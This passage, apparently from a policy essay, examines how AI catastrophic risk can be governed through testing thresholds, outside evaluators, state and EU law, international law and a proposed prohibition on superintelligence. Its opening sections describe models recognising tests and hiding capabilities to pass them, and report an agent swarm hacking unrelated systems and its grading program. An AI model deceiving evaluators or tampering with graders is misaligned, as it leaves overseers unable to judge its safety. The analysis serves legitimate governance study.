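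A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would, or hide what it can do. Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and safe systems always pass. If the test catches 90 percent of dangerous systems, a pass reduces the chance of danger to 1.1 percent. If dangerous systems can usually deceive the testers, and the test catches only 20 percent of them, a pass reduces it only to 8.2 percent. A 2 percent limit would permit release in the first case but not in the second. The testers would see the same pass in both, and could tell which case they were in only if they already knew how good the system was at deceiving them.

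Testing can also be dangerous, because staff have to run a model before they know whether it is safe. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident that year in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program grading their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over much of the internet.

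Häggström's conclusion that the whole procedure is circular and strictly speaking useless goes too far, because failing a test shows that a model is dangerous. Tests are much better at excluding a system than at clearing it, so the burden of proof is very important. Deceptive systems will get through if companies may release any system that nobody has shown to be dangerous, but if companies must first prove that a system is safe, tests alone may never be enough.

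Anthropic has already had trouble with its own tests. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and relied more on subjective judgement than it would like. The company now asks for a "strong argument" that a system is safe, which can draw on monitoring and security as well as tests. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes an argument strong.

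### Access for outside evaluators

Such an argument is more credible if outsiders can check it. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing of his company's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and can publish their disagreements.

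Anthropic has since gone further than its policy requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six METR staff members have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

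This access makes it harder for a company to stop testing after one good result, a weakness of probability limits. But the evaluators can only report what they find, so if METR thinks a model is too dangerous, Anthropic and OpenAI can still train or release it unless a law stops them.

### Whether the law can forbid a model

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It sets no limit on the probability of such an incident, and no official can forbid a model for being too dangerous.

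SB 53 does, however, require a company to follow the framework it publishes. A company that promised to halt a dangerous project and then continued it could face a fine of up to $1 million. This makes existing promises more binding but discourages companies from making new ones. Companies can also change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and explain why they changed it.

New York came closer to a true exclusion rule with the RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025. That version would have prohibited releasing a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments, and the final version drops the prohibition. From January 2027, it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious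 incidents within 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million.

The European Union's rules are stronger. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its 2025 code of practice agree to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks, including loss of human control, to be acceptable. This commitment covers training and internal use as well as release, and companies must leave a safety margin in case their estimates are wrong. However, signing is voluntary, and companies write their own criteria for what is acceptable. The AI Act itself is binding. It allows the European Commission to require a company to restrict a model's availability on the European market, or withdraw or recall it, but this power doesn't amount to a ban on training a model.

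In the United States, Anthropic has circulated a bill that would let the federal government block a model, but only if it first showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence and that the bill would override some state laws. The government would bear the burden of proof, which should instead fall on the developer if tests can rarely show that a system is dangerous before it does harm.

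Amodei's November essay supports a broader power. In passages quoted by Lifland, he says the government should be able to block any training, internal use or release that poses "an unacceptable risk to the public", following a clear administrative process. This would be a real exclusion rule, but officials would have to decide what "unacceptable" means. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Lifland supports the blocking power because he trusts companies even less than officials to weigh the risks, but he expects bitter disputes and would prefer to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research.

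### International law and cost–benefit analysis

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires states to regulate AI without waiting for proof if the risk of extinction from it is real but uncertain. In their view, the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and now covers any existential risk, not only environmental ones. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which obliges states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them.

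The argument's first step is the weakest, because lawyers disagree about the principle's exact content and whether it binds states that have not accepted it. Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only a duty to do something, which a government could satisfy by requiring tests or safety reports. Like the Rio Declaration, it removes an excuse for inaction but doesn't forbid any particular system.

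Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, takes the opposite approach by trying to improve cost–benefit analysis. Circular A-4 contains the US government's instructions for comparing the costs and benefits of new regulations. Phillips-Robins would add guidance on threats that could kill tens of millions of people. Agencies would have to allow for extreme outcomes, and explain their reasoning carefully in words whenever the result depended on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. Phillips-Robins also proposes a separate set of principles, under which agencies should not ignore a risk merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold.

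Phillips-Robins agrees with Sunstein that the precautionary principle is not a clear guide when every policy has risks and, like Savage's followers, thinks that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign to events. People who say nobody can estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway still take the train, and wouldn't if they thought an attack likely. But their choice shows only that they think the chance is below some level, not whether they would put it at one in a million or one in a billion. A cost–benefit analysis of catastrophic risk can depend on that difference.

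The circular also allows cost-effectiveness analysis, in which an agency sets a target and finds the cheapest way to reach it. If the target were a maximum risk of catastrophe, it would work much like a threshold rule. The Biden administration revised the circular in 2023, and the Trump administration restored the 2003 version in 2025. Both versions guide regulators, so neither could stop a company from training a model unless an agency had the power to stop the training.

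### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The strictest prominent proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. Unlike a rule on release, this prohibition would apply before anyone had created the system. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI.

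The first condition puts the burden of proof on developers without setting a numerical limit on risk. The statement need not imply zero tolerance for risk, because scientists could agree that a system was safe while accepting a small chance that they were wrong. The second condition reflects Häggström's view that a company may not take such a risk on everyone's behalf, even for a good reason. A developer with a convincing safety case would still have to wait for the public's agreement.

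A government would need to turn both conditions into law. It would have to define superintelligence so that inspectors could recognise it during training, decide whose agreement counts as a consensus, and persuade other countries to do the same. The statement sets no date for reviewing the prohibition, so a lasting scientific disagreement could keep it in place indefinitely. Munthe's fixed end point was meant to prevent this.
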